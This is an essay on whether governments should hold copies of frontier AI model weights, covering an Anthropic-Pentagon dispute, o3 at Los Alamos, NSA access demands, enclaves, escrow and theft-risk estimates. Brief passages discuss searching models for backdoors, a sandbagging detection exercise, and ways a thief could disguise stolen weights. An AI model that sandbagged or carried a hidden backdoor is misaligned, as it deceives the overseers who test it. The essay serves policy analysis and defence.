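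Neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to switch Claude off remotely. The appeals court relied on Claude's trained refusals, which are part of the weights. An agency could run a copy of the weights on its own computers and still meet the same refusals, unless it had the skill and the legal right to retrain the model. In April, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, had welcomed the same court's refusal to suspend the designation while it heard the case. He said, in remarks reported by MeriTalk, that the military needs "full access to Anthropic's models" and that operational control belongs to the government. His remarks conflated separate ideas, since "full access" could mean a contract without exclusions, a model without refusals or a copy of the weights.

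Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon contracts but can work with other agencies.

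The break also raised the question of how a developer can confirm that copies of its model have been deleted. In March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days, while requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. A developer without access to a classified network can't delete its model from that network itself, so it has to rely on assurances from the government and the cloud company that no copy remains in a backup.

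### Sealed machines on government sites

An agency that doesn't want to depend on a cloud company's data centre can keep the hardware in its own building. Google sells a version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, that runs on a customer's premises and can be air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or to Google. In 2025 Google and Nvidia announced that this product would run Gemini models on Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and that Nvidia's enclave technology would protect both the customer's prompts and Google's model. Google was among the eight companies in the Pentagon's May announcement, but the department didn't specify which Google products it would use.

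In a sealed machine, the weights stay encrypted on disk, and the processor decrypts them only inside the enclave. The agency controls the power switch and the network, so it can stop the model at any time. The vendor doesn't see the queries. To update the model, someone has to bring a new encrypted file to the site.

The air gap makes the decryption key harder to protect. A connected enclave can prove to the developer over the network that it is running the approved software, and the developer can then release the key. An isolated machine can't do this, so either a device on the site stores the key, or cleared staff bring it in and check the machine whenever it restarts. A stored key is more convenient, but the agency then has the encrypted weights, the key and the hardware in one building.

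The vendor could gain some power to stop the model by adding a licence that expires unless its staff renew it in person. A military customer would probably object, since a missed visit could shut down the model during an operation. Without such a licence, a sealed machine can keep working even if the vendor withdraws from the contract or goes out of business.

How well the seal protects the weights depends mostly on who has time alone with the machine, because the known physical attacks on enclaves are quick and cheap. A vendor that locks the server room and keeps its own staff on site is better protected than one that ships the machine and keeps no staff there.

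### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear-weapons laboratory in New Mexico, provides the clearest public case of a developer delivering frontier weights to a government computer. In early 2025 the laboratory announced that it would "install" OpenAI's latest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to deploy them.

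An OpenAI representative brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases and with armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Vox is the only source for the briefcases, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running o3 on its own Nvidia processors. Venado was on a classified network, and a model can run on a closed network only if its weights are stored there.

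Vox reports that Venado joined the classified network in August, while the laboratory wrote in late August only that the move had happened "earlier this year". If Vox is right, the weights spent about three months at Los Alamos before the machine moved to the more restricted classified network. According to Vox, the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet.

Neither account indicates whether the files in the briefcases were encrypted. Encryption would have protected them on the journey, but Venado still needs readable weights to run the model. Venado's main processors are Arm-based chips from Nvidia, so it can't use the Intel and AMD enclaves from OpenMined's trials. Unless OpenAI arranged some other protection, administrators with full control of Venado could copy o3 from its memory or disks. The laboratory therefore very probably has custody of the model, even if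 its contract forbids copying.

The public record also does not show who administers the software. OpenAI or Microsoft may have employees with security clearances at the site, and OpenAI may have kept the right to approve any retraining. These terms matter more than they would in a cloud, because a laboratory with the weights and a supercomputer could retrain the model on its own classified data. Los Alamos holds data from more than a thousand American nuclear tests. A version of o3 trained on that data would probably be classified, so OpenAI could not take it back to its ordinary offices.

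In its February 2026 statement on its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI presented cloud-only deployment as one of its main safeguards. In 2025, however, it had delivered o3 to Los Alamos, a Department of Energy laboratory. The cloud-only rule is therefore a term of one agreement, and other agencies can ask for the same arrangement as Los Alamos.

Delivery also has drawbacks for the government. When Venado moved to the classified network, some unclassified research projects lost access to it. Custody lets the laboratory keep o3 for as long as it likes, but the model doesn't change after delivery, and o3 is now far behind the newest systems. For each upgrade, the laboratory needs OpenAI to agree to another delivery. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it".

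### The NSA's request for every model

On 27 August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market. DiMolfetta (2026) first reported the remark in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Kosiba said talks were under way with several developers, according to ExecutiveGov's (2026) summary. He didn't name them, say which models the agency already uses, or confirm that any developer had given it a model before public release.

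He didn't settle what "access" would mean either. ExecutiveGov lists three possibilities: a service hosted by the company, a model running in an environment the government controls, and use of a model to test the security of classified networks. The company would keep custody of the weights if it hosted the service, but a government-controlled environment could give custody to the NSA. The third possibility is a use of the model, and the agency could pursue it with either kind of access.

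The NSA wants these models for two purposes that call for different terms. Under Executive Order 14409, it decides which models count as covered frontier models, and a temporary login might be enough for that. It also wants to acquire and field new AI systems faster, in line with a separate presidential directive from June 2026, and for that it needs lasting access on its own networks. A developer that gives the agency 30 days of access to a model for testing hasn't agreed to supply it for intelligence work. In March, OpenAI announced that its Pentagon agreement didn't cover intelligence agencies such as the NSA and that serving them would require a new agreement.

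The NSA can download open-weight models, so it needs nobody's permission to use them. ExecutiveGov reported that the White House had told leading developers in August that the testing programme would exclude such models, but Conner still listed their status as an open question in October.

### How many custodians each form adds

The number of new custodians depends on which companies already hold the weights and who has administrator rights on the new machine. The table treats the developer and the cloud company that already serves its model to paying customers as existing custodians.

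| Form of supply | Organisations that gain custody | New copies |
|---|---|---|
| Company-hosted service | None | None |
| Classified commercial cloud | None if the same cloud company runs it, otherwise one | At least one for each network |
| Sealed machine on a government site | One, unless the enclave can withstand its host | One for each machine |
| Weights delivered to a government computer | At least one | At least one for each site |

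Counting the organisations that hold a model's weights understates the risk of running it on a classified cloud. Amazon already serves Claude to commercial customers, so running Claude Gov adds no new company to the list of custodians. But the classified data centre has its own servers and cleared administrators, and a foreign intelligence service might recruit any of those administrators. A company such as Palantir, whose software connects officials to the model, is a user if its staff can only send queries and becomes another custodian only if they can reach the server's memory or storage.

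When the agency's own staff look after the hardware of a sealed machine, it is prudent to count the agency as a custodian. A contractor that runs the site may also be a custodian.

Outsiders cannot easily count the custodians of the weights at Los Alamos, even though the delivery itself was simple. The government owns the laboratory, but a contractor, Triad National Security, operates it, and Triad's administrators very probably have custody. Microsoft would also have custody if its part in the deployment included administrator rights on Venado. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the two other nuclear-weapons laboratories, also use o3 on Venado, but they do not have custody as long as they can only query it.

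Sharing one government machine among the three laboratories reduces the risk considerably. At the illustrative 2% yearly risk per custodian, a developer, its cloud company and the shared machine have a combined risk of 5.9%, compared with 9.6% if each laboratory had its own machine. A classified site may well be better guarded than a developer's office, which would lower both figures, but three copies would still be riskier than one.

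If the NSA held the weights of every closed model, an intruder or disloyal administrator there could steal the models of every leading American developer at once, even though each developer would have added only one custodian.

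## Which national-security purposes need a government copy

A government needs its own copy of a frontier model for only a few purposes. Officials can test a model, investigate its developer and order it switched off without holding the weights. The case for a copy is stronger if the armed forces come to depend on a model that its vendor could withdraw, or need to use one without a network connection.

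The table lists ten purposes, the least access that would serve each, and what a government would lose without custody. A model on a classified commercial cloud counts here as outside government custody because the cloud company's staff administer the servers.

| Purpose | Least access that would serve it | What the government loses without custody | Does it need a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | An interface with safeguards off, plus a fine-tuning service | Private questions, and reruns after the account closes | No |
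| Testing with classified nuclear or biological material | A model on a classified cloud for the length of the test | Independence from the cloud company's cleared staff | Rarely |
| Looking for backdoors | White-box work on the developer's premises, plus training records | Unlimited time, and secrecy about what it suspects | Rarely |
| Investigating an incident | Logs, raw reasoning, staff and a preserved checkpoint | Very little | No |
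| Recognising stolen weights | Hashes and a small sample of the weights | Some certainty if the thief has disguised the file | No |
| Retraining on classified data | A copy in an accredited data centre with cleared staff | Sole control of the retrained model | Often |
| Hiding intelligence queries from the vendor | A classified cloud that the vendor can't see into | Independence from the cloud company's cleared staff | No |
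| Operating where links are cut | A model on a local machine | The use itself, unless a sealed machine holds | Yes, but not always of a frontier model |
| Continuing if the vendor fails, refuses or is attacked | A second supplier, or a copy in escrow | Certainty that the current model keeps running | Sometimes |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Legal power and a way to check compliance | Nothing | No |

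### Capability tests, classified science and backdoors

A government doesn't need custody to rerun an ordinary capability test if the developer promises to keep each tested checkpoint available for a year or two. Storing a terabyte is cheap, and the testers would need processors only to rerun a test.

Tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons are harder to run on a developer's servers, because the answers may be as secret as the questions. American law treats information about nuclear-weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and that may apply to a model's output too. If a developer's ordinary servers logged a correct answer, the developer could be storing nuclear secrets.

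The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, avoided this problem in 2024 by testing Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret environment. It later gave the company a list of warning signs that engineers could use without seeing the agency's secrets. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and reported in August 2025 that it had been 96% accurate in preliminary tests. Biological tests raise the problem less often, because most knowledge of dangerous biology is in published papers and testers can often substitute a harmless organism for a dangerous one.

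If an agency still insists on running the model on its own machine, a short loan of the weights is much less risky than a permanent copy. At the illustrative theft risk of 2% a year per custodian, a four-week loan carries a risk of about 0.15%. The developer's staff would have to watch the agency destroy the disks afterwards, and they still couldn't rule out a copy made earlier.

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. The developer, a disloyal employee, or a foreign service that tampered with the training data could have planted it. An agency that suspected the developer would have good reason to want a copy, because it could then search for months without revealing what it was looking for.

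But such a search needs more than the weights. In UK AISI's sandbagging game, investigators who could read activations and retrain the models still judged only two of five models correctly. Training records, which stay with the developer, may show who added which data and when. Inspectors on the developer's premises can use these records and the model together, so they can investigate most suspicions better than an agency that has only a copy of the weights.

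In May 2026, an appeals court held a hearing on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, told the company's lawyer to set aside the idea of a kill switch, because the Pentagon would still worry that "the model is unpredictable" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Unpredictability would be just as much a concern with a copy in the Pentagon's own building.

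### Incidents and stolen weights

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have learned little from a copy of the model behind it, because the evidence was in messages and transcripts. A copy would have let them question the model, which OpenAI had deactivated. But a government could do that without its own copy if it had the power to order a developer to preserve a checkpoint and run investigators' queries on it.

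Such an order has to arrive quickly. Anthropic said in its June statement that it requires customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. If the company deletes the records after that, an investigator can't reconstruct them, even with a complete set of weights.

A government can usually recognise stolen weights from a small sample of the originals. Suppose an intelligence service obtains a file from a foreign laboratory. If the thief hasn't altered the file, its hash will match one the developer has provided. If the thief has lightly retrained the model, the hash will differ, but most of the weights will have barely changed and will still closely match the sample.

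The developer could therefore give the government the values of 10,000 weights at randomly chosen positions. The correlation between such samples from two unrelated models would normally be within about 0.02 of zero, while the correlation between a model and a lightly retrained copy should be close to 1. The sample would be useless to anyone who stole it, because it would contain only a hundred-millionth of the weights in a trillion-weight model.

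A careful thief could defeat this check by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the position of every weight without changing the model's answers. The agency would then need the developer's help to match the two files. It might hesitate to ask, because the request would reveal that it had a source inside the foreign laboratory. For this purpose, that is the only real drawback of not having a government copy, and it seems too small to justify holding every developer's weights.

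### Secret queries and retraining on secrets

Much government use of AI does not need to be kept secret from the vendor. Executive Order 14409 directs CISA, the cyber-defence agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered frontier models where appropriate (Federal Register), and a rural hospital would not be expected to store the weights.

Intelligence agencies have to hide their questions, but they can already do so without running the servers, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. The cloud company's cleared staff could still leak them, but the agencies already trust such staff with the secret documents on the same network.

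Hiding the queries from the vendor also removes a check on the agency. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, describes a contract near completion that would bar the model from processing Americans' data. If Anthropic couldn't see the queries, it couldn't tell whether the NSA complied. Enforcement would then depend on the government's own inspectors and courts, wherever the weights were held.

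Retraining a model on secret data is a stronger reason for the government to hold a copy. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a US defence official told MIT Technology Review about plans to put copies of commercial models in accredited data centres and train them on classified material. Until now, the models on classified networks could read secret documents but weren't trained on them. The Pentagon would own the data, and the vendors' employees would see it only rarely and with a clearance.

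A model trained on surveillance reports may repeat them to anyone who can question it, so the government has to control who does. It may still not need the whole model. One common technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For a table of weights **W** with 8,192 rows and columns, the retrained model uses

**W** + **BA**,

where **B** has 8,192 rows and 16 columns and **A** has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. The table has about 67 million numbers and the add-on about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The agency could lock up the add-on, which contains its secrets, while the cloud company stored the original weights. The two have to meet on one machine whenever the model runs, and whoever administers that machine can copy both. But if the cloud company runs it, the agency needs custody only of the part it made.

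It is also unclear how much better a retrained model would do than one that is given the documents it needs to read. The Pentagon intends to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. If reading works nearly as well, retraining is not much of a reason for the government to have a copy.

### Stopping a model

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best evidence that a government can stop a model without holding a copy of it. Anthropic complied the day it received the letter, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

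Officials who order a company to stop running a model need a way to check that it obeys. They can test the public service with an ordinary account. Checking whether the company still runs the model internally is harder and requires server records or an on-site inspector. A government copy of the weights does not show what the company's computers are running.

The reasons given for the June order were weak. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could find the same flaws. Officials could have settled that point by using an account without safeguards for a few days, so better testing would have helped them more than custody of the weights. Anthropic wants the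 government to be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statute that sets out a fair process.

### When the vendor fails or refuses

The firmest official demand for assured supply is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. He wants a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". Defence and intelligence agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

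The memorandum never mentions weights, but its wording leans towards custody because it concerns what a vendor is *able* to do. A contract can forbid a company to switch off a service it hosts, but the company would still be able to do it. Keeping a copy on a network that the developer can't reach removes that ability, at least for the developer, and Claude Gov was already such a copy.

OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 fits the memorandum less well, because a company that runs and updates the classifiers on a classified network can presumably block a request. The cloud companies are commercial too, and they can switch off a server. Read strictly, the memorandum would rule out every arrangement except a machine that the government runs itself. That probably wasn't the intent, since the memorandum lists "contractual clauses" among the acceptable means.

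A copy would protect a government against some of the ways a vendor could fail to supply it. If the company went bankrupt, lost its data centres to an attack or withdrew the model, an agency with the weights and enough computers could keep using it. The copy wouldn't help if the company declined to supply its next model. Katsas made this point in May, telling Anthropic's lawyer that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today".

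A government copy also does not help when the model itself refuses, because the tendency to refuse is trained into the weights. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) recounts the Pentagon's fear that people might die if Claude refused during an operation. The Pentagon could address that fear by asking for a version trained without those refusals, which a vendor can supply on a classified cloud as easily as on a disk.

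The government itself caused the best-documented case of an agency losing a frontier model in 2026. In April, two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). In June, the export order cut off parts of the agency from Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said some analysts got the news on a Friday. Another source thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

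A copy of Mythos 5 on the NSA's own network would have kept working, so the episode supports custody, but it more strongly supports drafting orders carefully. The analysts presumably lost access only because an order aimed at foreign nationals led to a complete shutdown. The government could have kept its own agencies connected for far less than it would cost to store and guard the weights.

America's allies have a better claim to a copy. The shutdown also cut off Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026) notes that they had no warning. The NSA can ask the White House for an exception. Britain can ask too, but it has no standing inside the American government. A copy in Britain would have kept running whatever Washington decided about the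 service. But the United States could forbid the export of the weights or attach conditions to it, so Britain would need American permission for a copy meant to protect it from American orders.

Even an agency with a copy may lack the computers to use it. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies don't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. For these agencies, the shortage was a more immediate obstacle to continuity than the lack of a copy. Mythos can run on older chips, which supposedly made it the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks. The White House had approved $9 billion for new AI chips, but Congress still had to agree.

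### Where links are cut

The clearest case for a government copy is use without a network connection. The crew of a submarine on patrol can't query a data centre, and neither can staff at a base whose cables an enemy has cut. If they need a model, the weights have to be on a machine on site, and no contract or second supplier changes that.

This use also increases the number of copies fastest. Suppose a navy installs a model on 50 ships, and each machine has an independent 0.5% chance a year of losing its weights to capture, theft or a disloyal technician. The chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. Sealing the machines lowers the risk per ship, but an enemy who captures one gets time alone with it, which the physical attacks on enclaves require.

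However, a ship's crew will seldom need the most capable model. A smaller one may be good enough for translating intercepted messages, searching manuals and summarising reports, and it fits on the smaller computer that a ship can power and cool. If the navy uses a model whose weights are already public, an enemy that captures the machine gets no model it couldn't have downloaded, though it may also get the navy's data. OpenAI's refusal to put its models on devices in the field therefore hampers the armed forces less than it seems to, as long as they have an adequate model to use instead.

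### Substitutes for a standing copy

Businesses that depend on a supplier's software often use escrow. The supplier deposits its source code with a third party, which releases the code to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A government could ask for a full copy of a model to get the same protection.

The developer would encrypt the weights and the software needed to run them, then give the file to an escrow agent. A different organisation would hold the key. The escrow agent would check the file's hash against the version the government uses, and occasionally load the model on a guarded machine to confirm that it works. The government agency would keep computers ready to run the model. If a condition in the contract were met, the two holders would release the file and the key to the agency.

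Until then the escrow adds much less risk than a standing copy. Suppose the agent and the key holder each have an independent 2% chance a year of having what they hold stolen. A standing copy with the same annual risk has a 9.6% chance of being stolen within five years (1 − 0.98⁵). To use the escrowed model, a thief needs both the file and the key, but can steal them in different years, so the chance is 0.096², or about 0.9%. Test runs would raise that figure, because the agent has to decrypt the weights to perform them.

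The difficult part is deciding when the escrow opens. Bankruptcy is easy to establish from court filings, and an outage of, say, 72 hours is easy to measure. An attack on the developer is more troublesome, because an intruder might cause an outage to make the escrow release the weights to an agency with weaker security.

Officials would most want the escrow to open when a vendor refuses a use, and vendors would resist that condition most. A vendor's refusal would then have no practical effect. During the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, for example, Defense Secretary Hegseth could have overridden Anthropic's two exclusions by opening the escrow. A narrower condition seems more likely to win agreement. The escrow would open if the vendor stopped a service before an agreed notice period ended, and only for uses the contract already permitted. The agency would have time to find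 another supplier, and the vendor wouldn't have to support uses it had never accepted.

Someone also has to rule on disputes within hours. American surveillance law offers a partial model, letting the attorney general approve emergency wiretapping provided the government applies to a special court within seven days. But while a court can end a wiretap, it can't be sure of retrieving a terabyte of weights, so a judge on call should decide before the weights are released whenever an operation can wait a few hours.

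A second supplier is simpler and doesn't require anyone else to hold a copy of the first vendor's weights, though the second model needs its own custodians. NSPM-11 orders agencies to take models from several vendors, and the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements do so. If each of two suppliers has an independent 5% chance a year of becoming unavailable, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%. If 1 percentage point of each supplier's 5% risk comes from a shared cause, such as a cloud company that hosts both, that chance rises to about 1.2%.

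Two suppliers may also refuse the same thing. OpenAI's published limits cover mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, much as Anthropic's do, so switching vendors might not help an agency that wanted either. And a second supplier is no use when only one model can do the job, as the NSA reportedly found with its older chips.

Older, smaller and open-weight models can serve as a reserve for tasks that don't need a frontier model. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, and the agency may retrain it as it likes. A reserve model would be least useful in cyber defence, where an attacker may have a newer model than the defender. An agency could find out which work depends on its main model by switching that model off for a day every few months and recording what stops. Without such a drill, officials are likely to ask for custody of every model they use, because they don't know which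 ones they could do without.

A sealed machine would also keep working if the vendor withdrew or failed, but it suits only a vendor that trusts the government not to open it and is mainly worried about theft.

### The positions on government custody

The best argument for giving the state more control applies even if the vendor behaves well. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* maintains that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology is an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

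This account of the risk is right, because losing a system harms a military operation even if the supplier's motive was honourable. But the same argument would cover many ordinary suppliers. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a cloud company that would cut off a customer for unpaid bills is a supply-chain risk as well. Armed forces depend on contractors for nearly everything, and they manage that dependence with stocks, notice periods and rival suppliers. They should try the same methods first for AI models.

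Senators Hawley and Blumenthal want access that a company can't refuse, and their bill would let the Energy Secretary demand a model's weights. Voluntary testing may end just when a developer has something to hide, which is a good reason to make testing compulsory. But requiring developers to give inspectors full use of the model on the developers' own servers would address that risk, so it doesn't justify forcing them to hand over the weights.

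Some writers want the government to go further and run frontier AI development itself. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that private companies couldn't protect their weights from the Chinese state and that AI more capable than humans should come under a military chain of command. He expected the leading researchers to end up at a secure government site. A few months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

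This position is stronger on theft than a demand for copies, because the government would replace the existing custodians instead of joining them. If three custodians each have a 2% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 5.9%. Adding a very secure agency with a 1% risk raises it to 6.8%, while replacing all three with that agency cuts it to 1%. The benefit would be lost if a company also sold the model to the public from commercial clouds, because the old custodians would then hold the weights again. A single state project would also leave nobody outside the government with comparable technology, which would remove a check on whoever controlled the project.

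People who want few copies of the weights to exist argue that theft is irreversible. RAND urged developers to centralise their copies because a thief needs only the worst-guarded one. OpenAI's cloud-only rule for the Pentagon has a similar effect. Anthropic's support for a statutory blocking power shows that a developer can accept government authority without offering its weights. The argument from theft is sound even though both companies have a commercial interest in this view, since the weights are their most valuable property and control over them gives leverage in negotiations.

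Critics of government custody also fear abuse, because an agency with its own copy could train away a model's refusals and use it for surveillance that no company would learn about. NSPM-11 prohibits unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible, but the same government would judge whether they had complied. A vendor's refusal offers some protection, but it is a poor substitute for law because it depends on one company's opinions and stops mattering once the agency finds a supplier that will agree. Under either arrangement, courts and legislators would have to set the lasting limits on surveillance.

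### Compulsion and custody

A sceptic could reply that keeping the weights out of government custody is pointless, because a government that can compel a developer to hand them over at any time effectively has them already.

A standing government copy of the weights is exposed to theft every day, even when the agency doesn't need it, whereas a legal power to obtain the weights exposes nothing until someone uses it. For example, a foreign spy who broke into the Commerce Department in June 2026 might have found the letter to Anthropic, but not the model.

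Compelling a company also takes time and produces an order that the company can challenge in court. President Truman seized the American steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful less than two months later. In August 2026 Judge Lin struck down one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). An agency that already has the weights can use them for a new purpose without an order that a judge could review.

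The sceptic is right that these barriers can be low. The export order took effect within hours, before any court could consider it. The appeals court refused Anthropic's request to suspend the other designation, after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). An order to deliver weights could also be secret, known only to the company and a few officials. In a country without independent courts, a government with the power to compel delivery would face few obstacles to taking custody beyond the days needed to move the file and set up the computers.

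A copy that the government compels a developer to hand over is as easy to steal as one given voluntarily. If a court later rules that the order was unlawful, it can't guarantee that every copy is gone. A law that allowed such orders would therefore need to require the court hearing to take place before the developer delivers the copy.
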